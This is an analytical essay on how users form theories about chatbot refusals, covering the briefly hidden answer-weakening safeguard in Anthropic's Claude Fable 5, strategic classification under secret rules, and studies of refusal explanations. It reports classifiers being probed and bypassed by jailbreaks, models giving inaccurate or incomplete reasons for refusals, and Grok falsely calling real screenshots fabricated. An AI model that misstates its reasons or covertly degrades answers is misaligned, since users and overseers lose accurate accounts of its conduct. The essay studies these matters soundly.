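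The company could settle whether users' suspicions are right, and companies often respond with a denial. Kelley Cotter argues that this can make matters worse. Because a platform knows its own algorithm and its users don't, people whose suspicions were correct may start to doubt what they have seen when it says that shadowbanning doesn't happen. Cotter calls this "black box gaslighting". Her argument is a problem for the view that folk theories are just errors for an official account to correct, because the official account may be false, or true only in a narrow sense. For example, a company could deny "shadowbanning" and still demote posts under another name.

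The damage denials do depends on how often the suspicions are right. If a creator's audience has just lost interest, the platform's denial is accurate and the creator should believe it. Cotter's argument offers no way to distinguish that case from one where the suspicion is right, but it is a reason for users not to let a denial outweigh good evidence of their own.

A chatbot can issue a denial of this sort without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Grok told users that screenshots of its suspended account were fabricated, but people who had seen the suspension notice themselves had good reason to ignore that. A user who asks whether there is a hidden rule against some topic, and is told there isn't, usually has no comparable evidence to check the answer against.

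### The difference a chatbot's explanation makes

None of these studies involved a system that explains itself on request, as a chatbot does, but some of the findings should still hold. People who don't know that a separate program checks their pictures will probably blame the chatbot or their own wording, much as Eslami's participants blamed their friends. A wrong theory about refusals, like one about a feed, should also predict well when the cause it names is correlated with the real one, regardless of where the theory came from.

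The difference between theories people can act on and theories they can't should also apply to chatbots' explanations, though it becomes more troublesome there. "This violates our content policy" gives the user nothing to change, like the Eye of Providence theory. If the chatbot says instead that the fox's fur was the problem, the user has something to try and is likely to find this explanation more useful, even if the fur had nothing to do with it.

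It is unclear whether people will hold theories they get from a chatbot as loosely as many of DeVito and colleagues' participants held theirs. The researchers classified 61 percent of the participants' theories as malleable and 29 percent as rigid. One participant presented a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer challenged it. The participants had pieced their theories together from scattered observations and advice, and many of them knew it. Someone who got a theory from a chatbot can quote the chatbot, and might defend the theory more firmly for that reason. But participants with rigid theories tended to be those who relied on their own observations of the platform, so a theory someone has only been told might be easier to give up. The interviews don't show which is more likely.

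Checking one source against another may also work less well with chatbots. One of DeVito's participants had noticed that likes and comments seemed to affect the Facebook feed, and became confident of this when her boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, said the same. That was weak confirmation, but it came from someone else. When a user asks a chatbot about a hunch, the answer may come from similar posts in its training text or just repeat the hunch.

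This also weakens the argument that widely shared theories show a company what to investigate. When a hundred people who have never met arrive at the same theory from their own removed posts, something probably happened to all of them. But if they all got the same invented reason by asking one model why it refused, their agreement may reflect only what the model tends to write. Their reports would still be good evidence about which requests failed, since they saw that for themselves, but the reasons they give should count for much less.

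Chatbot users can experiment faster than social media users. Someone who changes their habits on Instagram may have to wait days to see a difference, while a refused prompt takes seconds to reword and send again. Chatbot users can even act on the theory that the selection is random, which didn't help anyone control the News Feed, by sending the same prompt again unchanged. If it goes through, the wording probably wasn't the problem. But people have to want to make the comparison. In the study by Eslami and colleagues, 12 of the 15 participants who already knew about Facebook's filter had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. Nobody had offered them an explanation that might have stopped them wondering why.

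## The view that some rules should stay hidden to prevent evasion

Anyone who can resend a refused prompt in seconds can find the limits of a rule fairly quickly, whatever their motive. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an anonymous tester called seconds0 gave it 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to see which ones its safety classifiers would block. They blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on high-school mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test shows that the classifiers were blocking harmless schoolwork, but someone hoping to misuse the model could have asked the same questions to learn roughly what the classifiers react to.

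The basic case for secrecy is that people can probe a rule they can see. Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of argument. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But a safety classifier has no key. It protects only as well as it recognizes harmful requests, and it sometimes misjudges them, so knowing where it fails helps an attacker. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic conceded that it probably can't prevent every "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. It aims to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use them at scale. If the defense relies partly on slowing attackers down, hiding the rules should help.

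A company can hide its rules to different degrees. It can name the topics it blocks but not the exact boundary, as Anthropic does for biology, or it can announce a block without giving the reason. The strongest form of secrecy is to hide the block itself. The tester seconds0 could count 43 blocks because each one was visible. If the model had answered all 120 questions but some of them badly, seconds0 would have had to work out which mistakes were deliberate. Anthropic built a safeguard of this kind into Fable 5 and dropped it about a day after the release.

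### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the announcement, it promised to discuss each new safeguard in turn and described three classifiers, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). Anthropic would inform users whenever one of these passed their request to Opus 4.8. The announcement didn't mention a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

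According to the original passage, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as those for help with designing AI chips or with the data pipelines and computer clusters used to train the most advanced language models. Fable itself would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective in a way that "will not be visible to the user". The company could alter the prompt before it reached the model, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retrain a small part of the model.

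Anthropic worried that a very capable model would help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, though it wasn't sure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a safeguard would also restrain the people most willing to ignore the terms. The passage gave no reason for keeping the safeguard secret, but the obvious one is to prevent evasion. A competitor who sees Opus 4.8 take over knows that something in the request triggered a classifier and can try again, while one who gets a mediocre answer may conclude that Fable isn't very good at the task.

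Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The effect on those organizations was probably not negligible. If they sent 0.1 percent of all traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30 percent of their requests. AI labs probably send far more traffic than the average customer, which would lower that share, perhaps by a lot.

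The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed approach and from safety experts who usually side with the company. Some objected to the restriction itself, so a visible safeguard wouldn't address their concern. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried.

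Others objected mainly to the concealment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without telling its user. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried that academic researchers wouldn't be able to measure the model's abilities.

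That worry was reasonable, because early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If anything similar happened in the finished version, users would have seen the model fail at their task and had no particular reason to suspect a safeguard.

Anthropic gave in on June 10. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologized. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces the notice from the company's developer account, which promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. Developers would also get a reason for each refusal. On June 11 Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card and noted this in the changelog. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but didn't think this fully repaired the broken trust.

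### False positives and the July complaints

The spokesperson also warned that users might experience more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. Part of the increase could come from visibility alone, because users can't tell when a hidden classifier caused a poor answer to a harmless question, but they can complain about any misfire that produces a notice. If people can see where a classifier stops them, the company may also have to block more harmless requests to keep those who test the limit from reaching anything dangerous.

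Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar buffer for cybersecurity, called a "safety margin". The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It went further in biology, blocking nearly all requests. A writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" on June 10 and was switched to the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

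On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. But it also said the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work that weaker models could do as well. If that's right, ordinary programmers were inconvenienced to block a technique that had unlocked nothing very dangerous.

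Within days of Fable's return, some users claimed it had been weakened. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that it censored basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Both complaints can be explained without a hidden safeguard. The coding complaint was correct, but Anthropic had announced that change in advance. The biology complaint is harder to judge, because the launch version had blocked almost all biology and users may have been noticing an old restriction for the first time.

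They don't rule one out, either. Testing whether Fable gave worse answers under its own name would have required running the same tasks before and after the suspension and excluding every answer that came from Opus. That would have been difficult, since *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even before the suspension professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. After June, users also knew that Anthropic had been willing to weaken answers secretly, which made the suspicion more reasonable than it would have been a month earlier.

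The visible false positives did become less common. In August, Anthropic reported that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests after rewriting the rules used to train the classifier and asking experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. With the next version, in September, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool around 60 percent fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards (*Made with Fable 5.1*). Some of that reduction came from a rule change that allows the new model to look for software vulnerabilities, which its predecessor was not allowed to do. Anthropic might have corrected these mistakes without hearing from users, but a hidden safeguard would have deprived it of their reports, because people can only report a misfire they can see.

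### What the companies tell their models to disclose

Anthropic's hidden safeguard conflicted with the spirit of its own instructions to Claude. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which describes the character and conduct it tries to train into Claude. Under the constitution, Claude may decline a request without giving its reasons, but it should be open about declining, and passing off a deliberately weakened answer as a full one is a form of dishonesty. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict the topics Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Claude may keep a system prompt confidential but may not deny having one.

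Anthropic could argue that Claude did nothing dishonest, because the constitution applies to Claude's conduct and the safeguard acted on Claude from outside. This distinction wouldn't have mattered much to someone who received the weakened answer.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, included similar requirements. Models had to be forthright about actions that a user might find surprising or consequential, and to acknowledge when they weren't allowed to share something. If a user asked how a model had reached a conclusion, it had to answer honestly, but it could give just an outline if the details were proprietary. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, honesty and transparency is now one of the document's five main values.

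Under these instructions, a model may withhold its reasons for refusing, but it shouldn't hide that it is refusing. However, the instructions can't make its stated reasons accurate when a separate classifier made the decision.

### Learning a hidden rule from other people's results

Computer scientists call the study of how people adapt to decision rules "strategic classification". In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in *Strategic Classification* (2016), an institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. People then change how they measure up under the rule whenever acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense of changing. For example, if a school starts admitting pupils from homes with many books because such children do well, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. If the institution knows how hard such changes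 are to make, it can allow for them by setting a higher bar.

People can still adapt to a rule that is kept secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues assume that people see who was accepted and who was rejected, estimate the rule from these results, and adapt to their estimate. Loan applicants might do this by comparing results with friends. The paper considers a rule designed to withstand gaming and defines the price of opacity as the rule's error rate when hidden minus its error rate when published. If the difference is positive, secrecy makes the institution's decisions less accurate.

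Suppose ten people each send a chatbot one request. A classifier scores how harmless each request looks, and there is one request at each score from 1 to 10. Those that score 5 or more are actually harmless, and the others aren't. People can reword a request to raise its score, but the answer is worth only enough to them to raise it by up to two points. They reword it only if they think it would otherwise fail and that two points would be enough for it to pass.

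| Lowest score the classifier accepts | What people believe it is | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7, because the company published it | None | 0% |
| 7 | 6, because they guessed | Blocks the harmless requests at 5 and 6 | 20% |
| 5 | 5, because the company published it | Answers the harmful requests at 3 and 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 4, because they guessed | None | 0% |

If the company publishes a cutoff of 7, the people at 5 and 6 reword their requests and get through. The person at 4 could only reach 6 and gives up, so the classifier makes no mistakes. If the company hides the same cutoff and people believe it is 6, the person at 5 rewords the request to reach 6, the person at 6 changes nothing, and the classifier blocks both. Hiding the cutoff lowers the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and all of its mistakes are blocked requests from harmless users.

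A cutoff of 5 has no margin for rewording, so publishing it lets two harmful requests through. Keeping it secret helps as long as people guess too low. The same subtraction gives minus 20 points, although this isn't strictly a price of opacity in the paper's sense because the rule wasn't designed to withstand gaming. The benefit shrinks once the person at 4 learns from somebody else's result that 5 is enough, because that request then gets through too.

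The paper also gives a general condition under which secrecy must do harm. Take everyone who would get a different result under the hidden rule because they guessed wrong. For each of them, one of the two results is right and the other is wrong. If the published rule has an error rate of *e*, it can be wrong about at most that share of people, so the hidden rule must be wrong about all the rest of this group. Writing *E* for the group's share of the population, we get:

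price of opacity ≥ *E* − 2*e*

Secrecy therefore costs accuracy whenever wrong guesses change the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges. In the first pair of rows, *E* is 20 percent and *e* is zero, which gives the 20 points. (The paper adds a small allowance for not having found the best possible rule.)

Two of the model's assumptions favor openness more than a chatbot company might accept. The first is that all errors count equally, but a company would rather block a thousand questions about protein than help one person build a biological weapon. The second is that harmless users will adapt to a published margin. The student who asks about protein probably won't reword the question. If the people at 5 and 6 don't reword theirs either, the published cutoff of 7 protects against harmful users but wrongly blocks them both. A hidden cutoff of 5 would let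 them through, at least until harmful users found it. Defenders of secrecy can fairly say that it lets a company use a narrower rule for a while.

Harmful users are likely to work out a hidden rule first, since they have more reason to keep trying. If the stakes are high enough to justify secrecy, the company will presumably want a wide margin as well, so a student with a harmless request still gets blocked and now doesn't know why. Anthropic used a very wide margin for Fable's biology classifiers and announced each fallback. Its hidden safeguard for AI development was more secretive than anything in the paper's model, in which people can at least see whether they were accepted. Hiding the outcome would have slowed evaders, but it would also have stopped a harmless researcher from adapting or complaining.

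### Explained removals on Reddit

Volunteer moderators on Reddit can remove a post without telling its author, who still sees it on their profile page and may not notice that it's gone from the community. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18 percent accepted the removal as appropriate, and 37 percent didn't understand the reason for it. When moderators removed posts silently, people made up folk theories about how moderation worked, which reinforced their bad opinion of it. Users who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to be willing to post there again.

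A person who feels fairly treated may still break the rule again, so the survey doesn't show whether explanations reduce violations. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, another 2019 paper by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, examined this in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that offering explanations was associated with lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over automated ones, which is encouraging for companies that would have to explain millions of refusals.

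The result counts against the fear that explaining a rule mainly teaches people to break it. It isn't conclusive, because moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often in communities or cases where people were likely to improve anyway. Removals could also have fallen because some users learned to get forbidden posts past the moderators, though there's no obvious reason to think many did. Most people who post in a hobby community want to take part in it and would rather follow a rule than fight it. The survey also included a few self-described trolls, some of whom provoked removals on purpose. An explanation won't reform them, and the average over all users is little evidence of how they would use it.

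### What a reason is worth to honest and evasive users

Whether a company should give a reason for a refusal depends on how much the reason helps each kind of user. Suppose a classifier has blocked a request because of one of five possible features, and changing that feature would get the request through. An honest user will try up to twice more, changing one feature each time. An evasive user will keep trying until something works. If the chatbot gives a reason, both users will start by changing the feature it names.

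| Reason the chatbot gives | Honest user's chance of success | Evasive user's average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 1 |
| Vague | 40% | 3 |
| False | 25% | 3.5 |

With the vague reason, both users have to guess. The honest user can test two of the five features, and the evasive user needs three tries on average. The false reason wastes the first try, so the honest user has one left for the remaining four features. By this reckoning, false reasons are a poor defense, because compared with vague ones they add half a try to the evasive user's average and reduce the honest user's chance of success by more than a third.

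Whether to replace a vague reason with a true one is harder to decide. The change raises the honest user's chance by 60 percentage points and saves the evasive user two tries. Those two tries could matter a great deal if the company suspends accounts after a few blocks, but they matter much less if an attacker can automate the search. In one of its internal tests of Fable, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short hacking task.

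A true reason is often more informative to some users than to others, though the example assumes otherwise. Someone who asks for help with a pathogen learns nothing new from the category "bio", but the same word can help a student who asked about protein understand a puzzling response. The student can then stop rewording the question, accept the weaker model for it, and report the mistake. A true reason that names only the topic can therefore give honest users much of what they need while revealing little to evaders, and the categories that Anthropic sends to developers are about this specific. More detail could still help the student, particularly if the classifier reacted to something in a file rather than in the question.

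It also matters whether the rule detects the harm itself or something that often accompanies it. If a classifier reliably recognized instructions for making a weapon, telling people so would help no one evade it, because they could get past it only by giving up the instructions. A classifier that relies on suspicious vocabulary is easier to evade, like the school's count of books, because people can change their wording and still ask for the same thing. The case for hiding a rule is therefore strongest when the rule is crude. But crude rules also produce the most false positives, so the people they wrongly block have the most to gain from an explanation.

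### Folk theories as a help to evaders

Users who compare refusals online act much like the loan applicants in Ghalme's model. Each person shares a few results, and everyone can estimate the rule from all of them. A company that hides its rules from individuals will therefore struggle to hide them from a large group for long, and it can't easily stop evaders from reading what honest users post.

The theories that accompany these results are probably less useful to evaders. In Popowski's experiment, people with completely wrong theories did little better than chance, and an evader who relied on a chatbot's invented reason could expect to do about as badly. A determined evader would test the reason and drop it, but a casual one might give up. Honest users may be the most likely to believe it, since they often want to avoid trouble rather than test a safeguard.

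Correct theories about how to get past a safeguard also tend to become less useful once they are public, because companies read them too. One of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable with harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, some combined with one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. The test was fairly narrow, and the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial. Still, the partner's result suggests that a safeguard can work even when the public knows that it exists, what it covers and many of the usual ways to attack it.

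In June, Anthropic started a program for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks, so that it could learn of new methods before they spread. It also proposed that the industry rate each jailbreak partly on "discoverability", meaning how easily someone could obtain the technique. A method already circulating online would score high. This approach seems a sensible compromise for the details of a working bypass, which help attackers far more than they help someone whose homework question was blocked, but it doesn't support hiding whether a safeguard has acted.

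Hidden action also leads users to form folk theories. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of Fable's answers in June were poor for ordinary reasons. Since the hidden safeguard was to affect 0.03 percent of traffic, a user who blamed it for a randomly chosen poor answer would have been wrong more than 99 times out of 100. For an organization that had 30 percent of its requests weakened, the same suspicion would usually have been right. Most users could have worked out that they were probably not affected, but only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard and estimated its reach.

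## How accurate are the reasons models give for refusing?

Much of the disagreement over folk theories is about how often a chatbot's stated reason is the real one. Outsiders can rarely check this for an ordinary refusal because they don't know the real cause. Researchers have therefore designed experiments in which they know the cause or can at least rule out some causes.

Accuracy can mean that a model correctly predicts which requests it will refuse, names what caused a particular refusal, or gives a reason that helps the person get a different result. A model that can do one of these can't necessarily do the others. It might predict a refusal without correctly identifying the cause. It might also name a real cause, but changing that part of the request won't help if another part would also lead to a refusal.

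### The kinds of reason models give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the responses. The models declined 77 percent of the requests in their own words. In another 2 percent of cases a safety filter stepped in and returned only an error, and the researchers left these out of their analysis. They divided the refusals by the reason given:

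| Reason | What the refusal appeals to | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Harm, illegality or the wrongness of the request | 70% |
| None | Nothing beyond the refusal itself | 23% |
| Policy | The model's rules, guidelines or training | 6% |
| Capacity | Something the model lacks, such as a tool, data or a body | 1% |

A reason counts as policy if it attributes the refusal to the company's rules ("My guidelines don't allow this") and as ethics if it presents the refusal as the model's own judgment ("this would hurt people"). Both reasons can be true of the same refusal, since companies train models to decline things that hurt people. Two of the researchers labeled 100 responses by hand and agreed on every reason. A language model matched their labels on 72 of the 77 refusals in that sample, then labeled the full set.

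Li and colleagues didn't test whether the reasons were true. Most of the moral claims probably were, because the researchers had kept only requests that a safety program labeled unsafe. But a true statement about a request may not be why the model refused it. If a model has learned to refuse anything that contains the word "bomb", it will refuse to explain how to build one. The reason "this could get people killed" would be true, even though the model was reacting to the word and not the danger. Detecting this would take a harmless request that contains the word, such as how to get bath bomb stains out of a tub, and the study had no harmless requests.

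The reasons also varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92 percent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-32B, an open model, cut its unexplained refusals from 18 to 9 percent and raised those that appealed to ethics from 75 to 83 percent. All the models received the same requests, so these differences probably reflect how companies train models to word a refusal more than what triggers one. Only 6 percent of refusals mentioned a rule or policy, so a user who wants to know the company's rules usually has to infer them from a moral judgment.

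### Predicting a refusal

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of the prediction, and Gondil compared its prediction with its response. The requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, and each came in three wordings.

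Accuracy can be a misleading score for this. A model that refuses one request in ten could be right 90 percent of the time by always predicting that it will help. Gondil therefore also used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a coming refusal. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Then

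d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Fifty percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. If a model predicts refusal equally often whether or not one is coming, its d′ is 0. GPT-5.2's published scores imply a hit rate of about 85 percent and a false alarm rate of about 8 percent, which gives 1.02 − (−1.38) = 2.40.

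| Model | d′ | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy on requests it refused 20–40% of the time | Accuracy on requests it refused 60–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Llama, an open model from Meta, had a high d′ but the lowest accuracy. It could distinguish requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal far too often. Even for requests it almost always answered, its predictions were right only 68.7 percent of the time.

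The results in the last two columns are weaker than they look. Each request came in three wordings, and a request near the boundary was normally one that the model refused in one or two of them. Predicting the more common result for all three wordings would therefore be right two times out of three. GPT-5.2 did about as well as that, Llama did no better, and the Claude models did only somewhat better. With only three tries, a refusal rate can also hardly come out near half, so the scarcity of requests refused about half the time is weak evidence for Gondil's conclusion that models switch sharply from answering to refusing.

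Gondil doesn't see the drop at the boundary as a failure of introspection, because inconsistent behavior is harder for anyone to predict. That's fair, but it doesn't help users much, because the requests they are unsure about tend to be near the boundary.

A model can predict its refusals well on clear cases without having any special knowledge of itself. Suppose someone who had never used Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse every request at the two most harmful of Gondil's five levels and answer the rest. The model refused 57 percent of requests at the second-highest level and 0.3 percent at the middle one. If it refused everything at the top level and answered everything at the two safest, this person would have been right about 93 percent of the time, as often as the model was about itself. A better test of self-knowledge would check whether a model predicts its own refusals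 better than another model can, but Gondil didn't make that comparison.

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85 percent of its predictions, and 98.3 percent of those were right. But 80 percent of GPT-5.2's wrong predictions also had the highest rating. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models, so these percentages may not apply to today's chatbots. The results cover only refusals by the model itself, not blocks by a separate classifier.

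### Naming the cause

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a system mainly for detecting changes in refusals that companies hadn't announced. It also collected many stated reasons for refusing a request that should have been harmless. The system sent a model the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a Wikipedia article. It used 3,121 articles on 421 social and political topics, most of them from the research list of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 20 from research on censorship in China. Every two weeks it tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on all the articles and searched the responses for phrases such as "I can't repeat".

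This design makes some stated reasons testable because the instruction never changes. If a model attributes a refusal to some feature of an article, the researchers can check whether it repeated other articles with the same feature.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the articles, and it usually blamed their length. In August 2025, for example, it declined to repeat the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China". It described the text as a "very long, detailed, and sensitive passage" and called repeating it impractical because of its length and complexity. The article was indeed longer than about 97 percent of the others. But by early September Dai and colleagues had more than 380 instances of GPT-4.1 repeating an even longer one. (Fewer than a hundred articles were longer, so these instances include the same articles on different dates.)

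Length alone therefore didn't cause the refusal, though it may have contributed. GPT-4.1 might be more likely to refuse a long article if it is also sensitive. The articles it refused most often were about American political figures, especially Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and such articles tend to be both long and sensitive.

Shortening a refused article tests the length explanation better than comparing different articles does. From mid-August, whenever a GPT model cited length, the researchers retried with only the article's first 19,000 characters, roughly the median length for the collection. The models accepted some of the shortened articles. Length may have been the real cause in those cases, although the cut also removed later content that could have caused the refusal. GPT-4.1 refused others again and still cited length, which is hard to believe because they were no longer than the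 typical article. Even with the retries, GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8 percent of its refusals, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.

GPT-5 refused only 1.2 percent of the articles and gave different reasons. It wouldn't repeat "Tech bro" because it couldn't verify recent claims about real people, or "Weinstein effect" because the allegations in it might be defamatory. Yet it repeated many other articles about public figures and recent events. The GPT models also sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's license allows anyone to copy its text with attribution. Copyright may still be the real reason for those refusals, because a model trained not to reproduce protected books could well refuse an encyclopedia article that looks like protected text.

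Chance also makes it harder to find the cause of a refusal. GPT-4.1 repeated 173 articles on some dates and refused to repeat them on others. It had previously repeated the article "Anti-abortion movements", but when the researchers sent the article another hundred times, it refused 75 times. The article's content can't fully explain why some of those attempts failed and others succeeded, so a stated reason could at most correctly identify something that made a refusal more likely.

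Li and colleagues would probably classify length under capacity, in a group that accounted for 1 percent of refusals. The two studies used different models, but the contrast still suggests that figures from plainly harmful requests are a poor guide to the reasons models give for refusing harmless ones. A model refusing a harmful request has an obvious and usually correct explanation available, but GPT-4.1 had no such explanation for refusing an encyclopedia article, so it gave one that sounded practical.

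Models also misdescribe their own workings when they are not refusing a request. In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it added two-digit numbers. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying, the method people learn in school, which it had presumably read about many times. Like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, it gave the explanation an outsider would expect.

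In another Anthropic study that year, researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the suggested answer but usually didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning. Users would find an omission like this harder to notice than a false statement, because every sentence of the explanation can be true. If a chatbot refuses a question partly because of something in an uploaded file, but explains only what is sensitive about the question, the user has no reason to look in the file.

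Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether models' reports about themselves stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes, as faithful reports should. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand, and to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with every action. One group of runs included a tool described as resetting the model's internal state and clearing accumulated strain. The tool did nothing, and no model completed the task.

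After using the tool with a soothing description and reply, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect on all four models, and no effect on Claude Opus 4.5. The soothing tool's description caused most of the drop. When Szeider kept that description but made the tool's reply neutral, the ratings fell just as much. In two of the four models, the ratings still fell after an explicit instruction to ignore such language and report only on the task's progress.

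These were ratings of strain, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. Szeider also allows that the description may have changed something inside the models, and that they reported this accurately. But if stated reasons depend on wording in the same way, a system prompt that often mentions copyright could lead a chatbot to cite copyright more often without changing what it refuses. A user can roughly repeat the test by asking for the reason in several neutral ways, each in a fresh copy of the conversation. If the answers conflict, they can't all be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

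### Giving a reason that someone can act on

Even a model that always named a true cause could give bad advice, because rules often overlap and a person who fixes one problem may then run into another. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this by turning seven sets of real rules into programs, so that a computer could list every cause of a denial exactly. Three sets covered American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the others controlled access to computer systems. Language models then received the rules, a request and the decision, and had to explain why the request was denied.

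In one example, a family applies for public housing with net assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either fact disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, produced an explanation that cited the excess assets and the correct regulation. If the family then brought its assets below $100,000 and reapplied, the agency would turn it down again, this time because of the home.

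Arunkumar V says that an explanation has recourse validity if changing only the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. To check this, write each reason for the denial as a set *R* containing the smallest group of facts that is enough for a denial by itself, leaving out what the person is asking for. Let *C* be the set of facts that the explanation cites and that the person may change. The explanation is valid if and only if

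*C* ∩ *R* is not empty, for every reason *R*

An explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. The family has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only assets fails, while one that cites both passes. A single fact is enough only when every reason includes it. In a set of rules based on the software site GitHub, for example, every reason for a denial involved the person's role, so a different role would have removed them all.

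Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. In the six rule systems other than GitHub's, at least 95 percent of the denials with several reasons had no single reason that would have been enough to cite. The five frontier models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave valid explanations for such denials 92 to 99 percent of the time, while the smallest open models did so 23 to 70 percent of the time. When a denial had four or more separate reasons, the frontier models averaged only 84 percent, though all but one were set to low reasoning effort. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93 percent on these denials, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78 percent.

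Checking that an explanation is true doesn't show whether it would help the person. Of the explanations that fully named at least one real reason, 37 percent would still have left the person with a denial. Arunkumar V also asked three language models to grade a sample for correctness. They gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations at least 4 points out of 5, and the grades differed little between explanations that would have worked and those that wouldn't.

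Recourse validity is also a generous standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would help, even if the explanation doesn't say which one. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the person, their specific advice worked in 8 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model.

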